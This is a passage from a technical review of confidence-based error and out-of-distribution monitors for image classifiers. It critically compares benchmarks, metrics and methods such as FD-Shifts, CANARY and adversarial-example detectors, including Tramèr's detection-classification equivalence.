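One of the two softmax scores is best or close to best in most rows, and no other score does well throughout. Judging a monitor only on familiar data can be misleading, since DeepGamblers has the lowest AURC in the table on ordinary tissue slides but by far the highest on slides from a new hospital.

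Softmax lost most clearly on new classes. When those classes came from TinyImageNet, the maximum logit had an AURC of 27.0%, compared with 32.1% for softmax. On the transformer, Mahalanobis distance also beat softmax in that test (22.2% against 25.5%), but it was much worse on ordinary wildlife photographs (18.8% against 8.6%). Softmax also lost to ConfidNet on both sets of tissue slides, and narrowly to DeVries and Taylor's method on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On ordinary tissue slides, however, DeVries and Taylor's method had more than three times softmax's AURC.

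The conclusion that softmax performs best also depends on treating plain softmax and softmax with dropout as one baseline. When the transformer was applied to a new hospital, the AURC was 6.3% for plain softmax and 30.4% for softmax with dropout. Much of this difference came from the classifier, which was 83.4% accurate without dropout and 60.5% accurate with it. An operator would have to choose between the two versions in advance.

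None of the scores compensated for the accuracy lost when the hospital changed. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 73.9%, so its error rate more than quadrupled. The softmax score also became worse at separating errors from correct predictions, with its AUROC falling from 89.2% to 71.2%.

Traub and colleagues later scored much of the same benchmark with AUGRC. The top three methods changed on five of the six ordinary test sets, and the DeepGamblers score rose from eighth to third of 13 on CIFAR-10. Still, no method beat plain softmax in every test, although dropout improved it in most. The case for softmax as a baseline therefore doesn't depend on the flaw in AURC.

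Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical fault that had been worsening softmax's results. When a network is very confident, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many top probabilities to exactly 1, so the monitor cannot rank those predictions against each other. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Earlier comparisons that used 32-bit softmax scores from such networks may have made new methods look better than they were.

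### Leaving out familiar errors

When FD-Shifts tests monitors on new classes, it first removes all familiar images that the classifier misclassified, so those errors are not counted. The test then contains only correctly classified familiar images, which the monitor should accept, and images of new classes, which it should reject.

Removing familiar images that the classifier mislabels keeps an OOD test focused on novelty. If they stay in, a standard test penalizes a monitor for rejecting them. Counting them as images to reject would fix that, but the score would then depend on how well the monitor catches familiar errors as well as new classes.

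However, the result no longer measures how many errors get through. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, the classifier mislabeled 693 familiar images, and another 100 images belonged to new classes. The FD-Shifts test would leave out the 693. A confidence score that ranked the 100 new-class images lowest would get the best possible result, even if all 693 errors got through at any practical threshold.

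FD-Shifts reports errors on familiar images separately, in its results for ordinary test sets. But a monitor with one score uses the same threshold for familiar and unfamiliar images. Readers can calculate the combined error rate at that threshold from the separate results that Averly and Chao reported, but not from two AURCs.

The mixture of images also has a large effect on these results. For softmax on CIFAR-10, the AURC was 42.9% with house numbers as the new classes and 19.8% with TinyImageNet. The AUROCs were close, at 95.8% and 96.9%, so the two sets were similar in difficulty. The AURCs differed mainly because the test used 26,032 house numbers but only 10,000 TinyImageNet images.

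AURC is useful for comparing scores on one dataset, but not for comparing datasets, because even a perfect detector's AURC depends on the accuracy a. A perfect detector accepts all the correct predictions first, so errors enter only once coverage exceeds a. Averaging the selective risk over all coverages then gives a minimum AURC of 1 − a + a·ln(a). After the removal, about 8,490 familiar images remain, so a is 24.6% with the house numbers and 45.9% with TinyImageNet. The minimum AURCs are about 40.9% and 18.4%, respectively.

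### One score for unfamiliarity and another for error

*From Misclassifications to Outliers*, the March 2026 paper in which Li and colleagues proposed two thresholds, puts the familiar errors back. Its tests mix ordinary and unfamiliar images and count a prediction as good only if the image is familiar and the label is right. The system accepts an input x if it passes both checks:

s_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID

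A high s_OOD means the input looks familiar, and a high s_ID means the prediction looks correct. An image of an unknown object may get a top softmax probability of 0.99 and pass the s_ID check, but fail the s_OOD check because its features are far from those of the training images.

Li and colleagues measure this with two "double scoring" (DS) metrics. DS-F1 uses these definitions:

precision = correct accepted predictions / all accepted predictions

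recall = correct accepted predictions / all familiar inputs

Suppose a test has 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and the system accepts 600 familiar images that it classifies correctly, 50 that it misclassifies, and 100 unfamiliar images. Precision is 600/750 (80%), recall is 600/1,000 (60%), and F1 is 69%. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Recall can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on familiar images, so a more accurate classifier makes higher recall possible.

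DS-AURC counts accepted unfamiliar images as errors, so selective risk in the example is 150/750, or 20%. Its coverage is the share of familiar images accepted, here 650/1,000, or 65%. Several pairs of thresholds may give the same coverage, so the metric takes the lowest selective risk at each coverage level and averages these values over all levels.

The next table shows the effect of adding a second score to softmax. Its first row gives the AURC of softmax alone, with coverage measured in the same way, and the other rows give DS-AURC. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest training features. ViM measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the directions in which familiar features mainly vary.

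| Score for unfamiliarity | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20.3% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Energy | 19.8% | 34.2% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.2% | 35.5% | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.7% | 33.5% | 22.9% | 7.9% |
| ViM | 19.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% | 8.2% |

On far-OOD images, the best of these scores reduced the average risk by 13% for CIFAR-100 and 21% for ImageNet. On near-OOD images, the reductions were only 3% and 6%. A second score therefore helps much more with inputs that look very different from the training data than with unknown classes that resemble known ones.

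These gains come partly from how the metrics are defined. Both metrics use thresholds chosen with the test labels, and setting τ_OOD low enough to accept everything reduces the system to plain softmax. Adding a second score therefore can't make the result worse, even if that score is random noise.

A fairer test fixes the thresholds in advance. Li and colleagues did this once, choosing thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then testing them on handwritten digits. Using both scores gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for softmax alone and 24.9% for ReAct alone. The best thresholds for the digits would have given the pair 31.9%. Using the CIFAR-10 thresholds instead lowered F1 by 5.9 points, about five times the 1.1-point gain from using both scores rather than ReAct alone.

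One of the paper's other results doesn't fit its definitions. Li and colleagues report that swapping the roles of softmax and ViM raised the DS-AURC on near-OOD images from 19.8% to 67.3%, and they conclude that ViM is a poor score for familiar errors. But an input is accepted only if both scores pass, so swapping them doesn't change which sets of inputs can be accepted. The difference must come from how the program searched for thresholds or handled the scores. ViM may still be poor at finding familiar errors, but this comparison isn't evidence of that.

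On near-OOD images, better training helped more than adding a second score. The same paper introduces SURE+, a training recipe that blends pairs of images, mixes images with textures, and averages the network's parameters during training. It also uses an optimizer that favors solutions where small changes to the parameters do little harm. On CIFAR-100, SURE+ raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax in both roles, DS-AURC fell from 20.2% to 17.3% on near-OOD images and from 36.8% to 31.4% on far-OOD images.

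Li and colleagues say that SURE+ gives the best results on both metrics for most scores, but not all. For example, on ImageNet with Mahalanobis distance, a simpler recipe that only mixes in textures did better on near-OOD images, with a DS-AURC of 14.0% compared with 15.5% for SURE+.

### How training changes which detector wins

If training changes the errors and the features, it may also change which score works best. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested 22 scores on the convolutional network VGG-13 and a fine-tuned vision transformer. They trained VGG-13 in three ways and grouped the unfamiliar datasets as near, mid or far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's features. Using both AURC and AUGRC, they identified groups of leading scores with no statistically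 significant difference between them.

| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Softmax and other scores based on probabilities | Softmax and other scores based on probabilities |
| Near-OOD | Energy and maximum logit | No single type |
| Mid-OOD | Mostly scores based on distances and angles between features | Mostly reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | Scores based on distances and angles between features | Mostly scores based on what a simplified model of the features leaves out |

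Reconstruction error measures how poorly a few typical patterns reproduce an input's features. The result for familiar errors agrees with FD-Shifts and held for both types of network. For unfamiliar inputs, the best score depended on the network and on how far the data had shifted.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this pattern to neural collapse, the tendency as training progresses for each class's last-layer features to bunch tightly around their average, for the class averages to spread out evenly, and for the final layer's weights to line up with those averages. VGG-13 was close to this state, but the fine-tuned transformer was not. Tight, well-separated clusters suit scores that measure an input's position relative to the classes. When the clusters are looser, the part of the features that the feature model doesn't explain can be more informative.

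They then used eight measurements of a new network's neural collapse to try to predict which scores would work on it, with no OOD data from that network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. The best score on the predictor's shortlist came close to the best of all 22. Compared with always using the strongest single score, this cut the average shortfall in AUGRC by 55% for near-OOD images, 75% for mid-OOD and 80% for far-OOD.

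However, the calculation uses whichever of the roughly eight shortlisted scores did best on the test, and an operator would have to choose among them without knowing which one that was. Compared with a random shortlist of the same size, which is a fairer baseline, the reductions were 36%, 36% and 65%. For ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist did about as well as the predicted one, so the method appears to work only between closely related convolutional networks.

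Like FD-Shifts, the study also leaves out misclassified familiar images when it tests unfamiliar ones. In its far-OOD tests on VGG-13, a score based on feature distances did best, but scores based on probabilities were better at catching errors on familiar images. If most of a system's errors are on familiar images, choosing the feature-distance score could let more of them through.

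## Confident errors on natural images

Softmax confidence did best overall in FD-Shifts, but a monitor that relies on it accepts every error made with high confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tried to catch some of these errors by adding a second score computed from the network's features. Across hundreds of shifted test sets, their combined monitor, CANARY, almost never did worse than softmax confidence alone, but the improvement was usually small.

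### What a single confidence number leaves out

The network Shin and Kim studied most closely, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, represents each image with 768 features. Softmax confidence reduces these to one number, so many different sets of features give the same confidence.

Suppose a network has two features, h₁ and h₂, and two classes, and the logit for "cat" exceeds the logit for "dog" by 2h₁ + h₂. If h₁ rises by 1 and h₂ falls by 2, the difference stays the same, and so does the confidence. The new combination of features may not match any cat in the training data, but a monitor that uses only confidence can't detect this.

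With 768 features, the gradient of the confidence points in the direction in which confidence rises fastest, and there are 767 independent directions at right angles to it. A small step in any of these leaves the confidence unchanged to first order, meaning that any change is negligible if the step is small enough. The gradient differs from image to image, so a large step may still change the confidence.

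Any smooth score that reduces the features to one number, including CANARY's, ignores 767 of 768 directions. Many of those directions may have nothing to do with errors, so the figure is less serious than it sounds. Shin and Kim accept that the argument shows only that a useful second score would have to use some of the ignored information. They used experiments to find out which of it helps.

### Why most distance scores add little

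Distance scores such as Mahalanobis distance use the whole feature vector, so they seem a natural complement to softmax. Shin and Kim built many versions, varying the directions measured, the type of distance, and whether they compared an image with all training images or only with those of its predicted class. On ViT-B/16, comparing with the predicted class raised the AUROC for errors by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance score alone. When they combined the score with softmax, the gain was about 0.2 points on every network.

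Their explanation is that most distances measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which confidence already reflects. An image whose features lie halfway between cats and dogs is far from the centre of both classes, and its softmax confidence is also low. The distance score flags an image that the monitor would have rejected anyway.

Gogulapati found something similar on CIFAR-10 images. Softmax confidence and entropy together detected errors with an AUROC of 92.35%. Adding the distance to the centre of the predicted class lowered it to 88.14%. Redundancy alone can't explain the fall, because giving the distance a weight of zero would have kept the AUROC at 92.35%. Logistic regression set the weights, and it fits error probabilities rather than directly optimizing the ranking that AUROC measures, so an added score can make a monitor worse if it is poorly weighted.

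### The four steps of CANARY

CANARY needs no further training of the classifier. It stores features from training images that the classifier got right, then processes each new image as follows:

1. Remove the main directions of variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the 512 directions in which the stored features vary most. CANARY subtracts the part of the new feature vector that lies along them. What remains is the residual, r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(h(x) − μ), where μ is the average stored vector and the columns of V are the 512 directions. For ViT-B/16, the residual occupies the other 256 dimensions.
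2. Find the distance from this residual to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the stored residuals of the predicted class.
3. Convert both scores to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images. The percentile s_m is the share of those images with lower softmax confidence than the new image, and s_r is the share with a larger distance. Low values are suspicious in both cases.
4. Combine the percentiles as S = w·ln(s_m) + (1 − w)·ln(s_r), and reject the images with the lowest S. The weight w is the one that best separates right from wrong predictions on ordinary validation images.

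The weight ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across the five main networks. An invented example shows how much difference this makes:

| Image | s_m | s_r | S with w = 0.70 | S with w = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fairly confident, with an unusual residual | 60% | 1% | −1.74 | −0.72 |
| Less confident, with a typical residual | 40% | 50% | −0.85 | −0.91 |

With a weight of 0.70, CANARY rejects the first image before the second, although the classifier is more confident about the first. With a weight of 0.95, the order is the same as with softmax alone. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 both use a weight of 0.95, so on those networks the distance can outweigh confidence only in extreme cases. This limits the harm from a misleading distance, but also the number of confident errors CANARY can catch.

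Shin and Kim use neighbour distance because residuals are distributed differently in different networks. In ViT-B/16 they nearly follow a bell curve, while in Swin-B, another transformer, extreme values are much more common. Neighbour distance came within 0.6 AUROC points of the best fitted distribution on the first kind of network and beat every fitted distribution on the second.

The first step, removing the main directions, seems to matter much less than Shin and Kim's explanation suggests. They write that a score is redundant unless it leaves out these directions. Yet when they varied the share of directions removed from 0 to 90%, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.21 points. On Swin-B, removing up to 512 directions changed it by less than 0.1 points, while the whole gain over softmax was 0.79 points. CANARY therefore keeps most of that gain if it measures distance in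 the full feature space. Removing the main directions does make the stored data smaller.

### Results on 385 shifted test sets

The main test used five ImageNet classifiers: ViT-B/16, ResNet-50, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4. Each faced 77 conditions, making 385 in all. Of the 77, 75 were synthetic corruptions, 15 types at five levels of severity. The others were two collections of real images:

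- ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a classifier had misread them.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes.

Shin and Kim also tested ObjectNet, a separately collected set of everyday objects, outside the 385. All these images belong to known classes.

Their main measure was the excess AURC, which is a monitor's AURC minus the lowest value possible at the classifier's accuracy. CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 conditions by this measure and in 379 by AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.02 points. Other detectors were much less reliable. TrustScore, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, lost up to 13.3 points, and a variant of Mahalanobis distance lost up to 43.8.

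The count of 382 reflects results on corruptions more than on natural images, which supplied only 10 of the 385 conditions. The corrupted sets also reuse the same photographs, so they are far from independent tests. A method that closely follows softmax can match it in nearly every condition without catching many more errors.

On real images, the AUROC for errors rose as follows, with softmax first and CANARY second:

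| Network | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | 68.4% → 68.7% | 82.7% → 82.9% | 82.2% → 82.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.4% → 55.6% | 82.4% → 83.1% | 81.0% → 81.2% |
| Swin-B | 66.9% → 68.0% | 82.0% → 83.9% | 79.4% → 80.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 69.8% → 71.2% | 83.7% → 85.2% | 81.8% → 82.6% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 62.4% → 64.0% | 81.3% → 84.1% | 80.2% → 82.0% |

These gains are generally larger than those on corrupted images, but the biggest is 2.8 points. ImageNet-A remains difficult for every network. Its photographs were chosen based on the errors of a ResNet-50, which probably explains why the ResNet-50 in the table does barely better than guessing.

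Shin and Kim report the AUGRC, the rate of undetected errors averaged over all levels of coverage, but not how many errors pass at a fixed threshold. Across the 77 conditions, CANARY lowered the AUGRC from 15.53% to 15.33% on EfficientNet-B4, from 9.61% to 9.51% on ConvNeXt-B, and from 9.82% to 9.80% on ViT-B/16. The largest reduction is only 2 fewer undetected errors per 1,000 predictions.

Even a perfect ranking has a positive AUGRC. Excess AURC, which adjusts for this, is more favourable to CANARY. It fell by 11% on EfficientNet-B4, 10% on Swin-B and 7% on ConvNeXt-B, but by only about 1% on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

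We can roughly estimate error recall by assuming that the scores of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold rejects 5% of the correct predictions on the shifted images. For ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-A, the AUROCs in the table imply that error recall rises from about 18% to 20%, so four errors in five still pass. For EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, where CANARY gained most, recall rises from about 35% to 41%. Real scores may not follow these curves, and a threshold set on ordinary images would reject a different share of correct predictions.

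CANARY also wasn't always the best detector on natural images. On ImageNet-R, fDBD, which uses the distance from an image's features to the boundaries between classes, had a higher AUROC than CANARY on all five networks. On ViT-B/16, the scores were 85.6% for fDBD and 82.9% for CANARY. But fDBD was worse than softmax on the corrupted images for every network. An operator who expected mainly drawings and sculptures might reasonably prefer fDBD, but CANARY would be safer if the operator didn't know what to expect.

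### Predicting the gain

CANARY tends to help more when softmax is worse at predicting errors on ordinary images. For EfficientNet-B4, softmax had an AUROC of 84.8% on the ordinary validation images, and CANARY's average gain under shift was 0.88 points. For ViT-B/16, the figures were 87.8% and 0.08 points. An operator can measure softmax's AUROC on ordinary images before deployment and use it to judge whether a second score is worth adding.

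Shin and Kim tested this with two ViT-B/16 networks that had been fine-tuned differently. The version with the weaker softmax ranking gained 0.42 points, compared with 0.08 for the other. They conclude that the quality of the softmax ranking drives the gain. One pair of networks is weak evidence of a cause, because fine-tuning changes the features as well as the confidence. Still, the two networks share a design, so differences between designs are less likely to explain the whole pattern. The version with the weaker ranking was also more accurate on ordinary images, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to which version would gain more.

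This method can't detect some errors. If a photograph of a dog produces features typical of correctly classified cats, the classifier's confidence is high and the distance to the cat class is small, so neither score flags the error. Shin and Kim acknowledge this but argue that many hard images aren't of this kind, because CANARY still improves on softmax on ImageNet-A. The improvement was at most 1.6 points, however, so it doesn't show that such errors are rare.

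### The gap to a perfect ranking

The excess AURC has a useful interpretation. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a monitor at each level of coverage with an ideal one that accepts all correct predictions before any wrong ones. If the classifier has accuracy a and the monitor accepts a share c of inputs, the accuracy of the ideal monitor's accepted predictions is:

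- 100%, if c ≤ a
- a/c, if c > a

The selective-classification gap is the accuracy of an ideal monitor's accepted predictions minus that of a real monitor's, when both accept the same share of predictions (the coverage). For example, if a classifier is 80% accurate, an ideal monitor that accepts 80% of its predictions accepts only correct ones. If 10% of the predictions that a real monitor accepts at that coverage are wrong, its gap is 10 points. The excess AURC is the average gap over all levels of coverage. On EfficientNet-B4, CANARY reduced this average from 8.75 to 7.80 points.

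Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between ideal and real accuracy to noisy labels, a classifier too weak for the task, poor ranking, limited test data, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and dataset shift. Their theorem bounds the gap by the sum of these parts, but it does not hold as printed. For example, if every image has an 80% chance of belonging to class 0 and the classifier always predicts class 1, it is right 20% of the time, so the ideal accuracy at 20% coverage is 100%. The real accuracy is only 20% because the images are indistinguishable, which leaves a gap of 80 points.

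Their formulas assign 20 points to noise and none to the weak classifier or the ranking. The formula for a weak classifier misses the other 60 points because it compares the chance that the prediction is right with the chance that the label is 1, and here the two are equal. Replacing the chance that the label is 1 with the chance that the best possible prediction is right recovers those points. This changes how the gap is divided, but not the gaps measured in the experiments.

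The analysis also explains why adjusting confidence often fails to catch more errors. Lowering all confidence values while preserving their order may improve calibration, but a monitor that accepts the most confident 80% of images still accepts the same ones. Dividing the logits by a temperature can swap the order of some images, though this is uncommon. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3), whose top probabilities are 57.6% and 51.2% at temperature 1, but 41.1% and 42.8% at temperature 3. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced it.

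The gap between real and ideal accuracy grew under shift. It widened with severity on CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, and it also widened on tissue slides from a new hospital. Part of this growth would occur even if the monitor ranked predictions as well as before, because a less accurate classifier makes more errors for the monitor to detect. If the AUROC is fixed, the excess of the AUGRC over its ideal value is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the classifier's accuracy. This excess is about five times larger at 50% accuracy than at 95%. A wider gap under shift therefore means that the system as a whole performs worse, but it doesn't prove that confidence has become a worse guide to errors.

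### Satellite images and the least confident 10%

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case with satellite images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested 16 networks, eight of them trained on satellite or aerial images, each with a simple classifier on top. They added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to four image collections, at five levels of severity. They then rejected the least confident 10% of predictions and measured how much more accurate the remaining predictions were.

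The improvement shrank towards zero as severity increased. It became slightly negative for one network under cloud and three under sensor noise, so the rejected predictions were right more often than the accepted ones. Motion blur reduced the improvement less.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that rejection can't avoid these errors because the classifiers make them confidently. The evidence of overconfidence is good. Averaged over the corrupted conditions, 9.9% of all images were misclassified with confidence above 90% and had features further than the median distance from those of the clean image. A monitor that accepted every prediction with confidence above 90% would let all of these errors through.

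However, overconfidence is only part of the reason that rejecting 10% of predictions stopped helping. When at least 10% of predictions are wrong, a perfect monitor would reject only wrong ones, raising accuracy from a to a/0.9. The largest possible gain is therefore a/9. The table applies this limit to the study's average accuracies and compares the excess AURC with that of a random ranking, which is −a·ln(a).

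| Condition | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from rejecting 10% | Excess AURC | Excess AURC of a random ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| Motion blur, most severe | 47% | 5.2 points | 14.8% | 35.5% |
| Cloud, middle severity | 34% | 3.8 points | 18.7% | 36.7% |
| Cloud, most severe | 15% | 1.7 points | 20.1% | 28.5% |

Under the heaviest cloud, 85% of predictions were wrong and the monitor rejected only 10%, so even a perfect ranking could have caught at most 12% of the errors and raised accuracy by only 1.7 points. The actual ranking also became worse, as its excess AURC moved closer to that of a random ranking. It remained better than random on average, so confidence was still somewhat informative. The last column is approximate because it uses averages over all networks and datasets.

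Unlike a monitor that always rejects 10% of images, one with a fixed threshold set on clean images would probably reject well over 10% of cloudy ones. Average confidence was close to the accuracy of 84% on clean images, but the reported calibration errors imply that it was at most about 65% under the heaviest cloud. Lehmann and colleagues don't report how many errors such a monitor would catch.

Recalibrating the satellite-trained networks on clean images with temperature scaling did not help under cloud, where their average calibration error stayed at about 40 points at middle severity. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, which models uncertainty directly, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

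The satellite-trained networks were more overconfident than those trained on ordinary photographs. On average, 14% of their predictions were confident errors, compared with 6% for the other group. Their features also changed less when the images were corrupted. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that confidence stays high because the features barely change. But one satellite-trained network, Panopticon, had stable features and made the fewest confident errors, so stability alone doesn't cause them.

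They propose basing rejection on features instead of confidence, as CANARY partly does. This might be difficult for the same networks, because if a cloudy image has nearly the same features as a clear one, its distance to the training images may also look normal. Nobody has tested CANARY on these networks.

### Two ways for rejection to fail

Rejecting the least confident predictions works well when the classifier is still right about most images and its errors tend to have lower confidence. Both conditions hold for clean images and much of ImageNet-R. They fail in different ways under heavy cloud and on ImageNet-A, and the two cases need different responses.

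Under heavy cloud, the classifier is wrong on 85% of images, so a monitor has little to gain from separating correct predictions from errors. An OOD detector that recognized the cloud could catch all the errors by rejecting every such image, without judging individual predictions.

ImageNet-A is harder because the photographs share no obvious condition that a detector could recognize, and many errors have about the same confidence as correct predictions. Improving the classifier helped more here than improving the monitor. Among three sizes of the same vision transformer, softmax had an AUROC on ImageNet-A of 65.6% with the smallest and 72.4% with the largest. This 6.8-point difference is more than four times CANARY's largest gain on the same images.

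## Inputs altered by an attacker

Researchers collected the photographs in ImageNet-A by searching existing images for ones that a classifier got wrong. An attacker can instead alter a photograph's pixels until the classifier gets it wrong. An attacker who knows about the monitor can also look for an alteration that the monitor accepts. Fog also causes errors, but it doesn't depend on which monitor is in use.

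A fixed attack, such as FGSM, alters images to fool the classifier without taking the monitor into account, as an adapting attacker would. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction between attacks on a classifier and attacks on its detector in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*. Most tests, including those of Guérin and colleagues, use fixed attacks.

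Suppose three fixed attacks each make a classifier misread all of 100 photographs. The monitor catches 90 of the 100 errors from each attack, an error recall of 90%, but the ten it misses are different photographs each time. An attacker who can pick the best of the three alterations for each photograph gets 30 errors past the monitor, so error recall falls to 70%. A real attacker can choose from far more than three alterations. The recall measured on a fixed attack is therefore at best an upper limit on recall against an adapting attacker, and it gives no lower limit.

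### High detection rates on four fixed attacks

In 2018, Lee and colleagues reported some of the best early results. Their monitor took a weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, with the weights fitted on ordinary and attacked images. The table gives its AUROC for separating attacked images from ordinary ones when applied to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Weights fitted on the same attack | Weights fitted on FGSM only |
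|---|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, a slower and more thorough search | 95.8% | 93.9% |

The last column suggests that the monitor could handle attacks it had not been tuned on, although all four attacks targeted only the classifier. The paper's introduction describes 95.8% as the share of attacked images caught when 95% of ordinary ones pass, but its results list that figure as an AUROC. An AUROC of 95.8% guarantees a recall of only about 17% at that threshold, although the actual recall was probably much higher.

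Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that many detectors of adversarial inputs had lower detection rates in later tests, which used attacks adapted to the detector.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr worked out what would follow if a high detection rate held against every alteration up to a given size. The size is the distance between the original and altered images, often measured as the largest change to any colour value. A size of 8/255 then means that no value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

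Treat the classifier and its monitor as one system that outputs either a class or "reject". This system is robust on a photograph at size d if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts the unaltered photograph and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance d.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. Tramèr proved that if such a system is robust on some share of photographs at size d, one can build a classifier with no "reject" option that labels at least the same share correctly under every alteration up to size d/2. The new classifier works as follows:

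1. Run the system on the image. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within d/2 of the one received for an image that the system accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

An example with two classes shows why this works. Suppose each image is a single number, with a cat photograph at 0 and a dog photograph at 6. The system labels numbers below 1 "cat" and numbers above 5 "dog", and rejects everything from 1 to 5. This system is robust at size 4. Altering the cat by up to 4 gives numbers from −4 to 4, which the system either labels "cat" or rejects. Altering the dog by up to 4 gives numbers from 2 to 10, which it either labels "dog" or rejects.

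The new classifier should then be robust at size 2. If an attacker moves the cat from 0 to 2, the system rejects it, so the classifier searches from 0 to 4. The only accepted numbers in that range are those below 1, all labelled "cat", so the classifier correctly outputs "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 3.5, the classifier searches from 1.5 to 5.5, finds only numbers labelled "dog", and wrongly outputs "dog". The original system still handles 3.5 correctly by rejecting it.

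The same argument holds for real images and any number of classes. The system accepts the original photograph, which is within d/2 of the altered one, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any image it finds is within d/2 of the altered one and therefore within d of the original, where the system never accepts a wrong label.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

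The converse also holds for the usual measures of distance. A classifier robust to alterations of size d/2 can be turned into a detector robust to alterations of size d by rejecting any image that lies within d/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. (Tramèr states this for every measure of distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between any two images, which some measures don't provide.) If computing time is ignored, the option to reject therefore at most doubles the size of alteration a system can withstand.

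### An audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any that researchers have built, the results probably don't hold against every attack.

The audit covered 14 detectors. For each one, Tramèr estimated the share of images on which the system was robust by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks, and classifier errors on ordinary images from 100%. For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which leaves 56%. This estimate is cautious because an image in two of these groups is subtracted twice.

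For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one available. The table shows three of the 12, including one by Miller and colleagues, and the two exceptions, by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. Some sizes limit the largest change to any colour value, and others limit the overall distance (the square root of the summed squared changes).

| Detector | Images | Size of alteration | Implied accuracy at half that size | Best classifier at half that size |
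|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per value | 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 overall | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 overall | 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 per value | 30% | 55% |

Raghuram and colleagues also reported results on handwritten digits for alterations with an overall size of up to 8.9, a claim that fails even without the theorem. That limit is larger than the average distance from an image of a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8.

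Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. This is a little unfair to researchers who never claimed to estimate the worst case. The audit shows that their figures shouldn't be read as recall against an attacker who adapts, but it doesn't show that they measured anything wrongly. Raghuram and colleagues did try to adapt their attack, but it was probably too weak.

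Tramèr also chose papers whose results were easy to convert, so 12 out of 14 isn't an estimate for the whole field. In a few cases the margin was small, such as 7% against 5%.

### How much the theorem proves

The classifier in the proof is useless in practice because it has to search too many images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, the search covers up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

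The claims made for the 12 detectors could still be true if a very robust classifier is possible with unlimited computing time. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out, but gives reasons to doubt it. Networks trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images can learn to classify every attacked training image correctly, yet they do much worse on new ones, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power. The construction needs no extra data, and it uses unlimited computing time only after training. This argument makes the 12 claims implausible but does not refute them.

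Systems with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed accuracy was 39% for a classifier against alterations of size 4/255 and 37% for a system with a "reject" option against alterations of size 8/255. With alterations twice as large, the figures were 33% for the classifier at 8/255 and 32% for the system with a "reject" option at 16/255.

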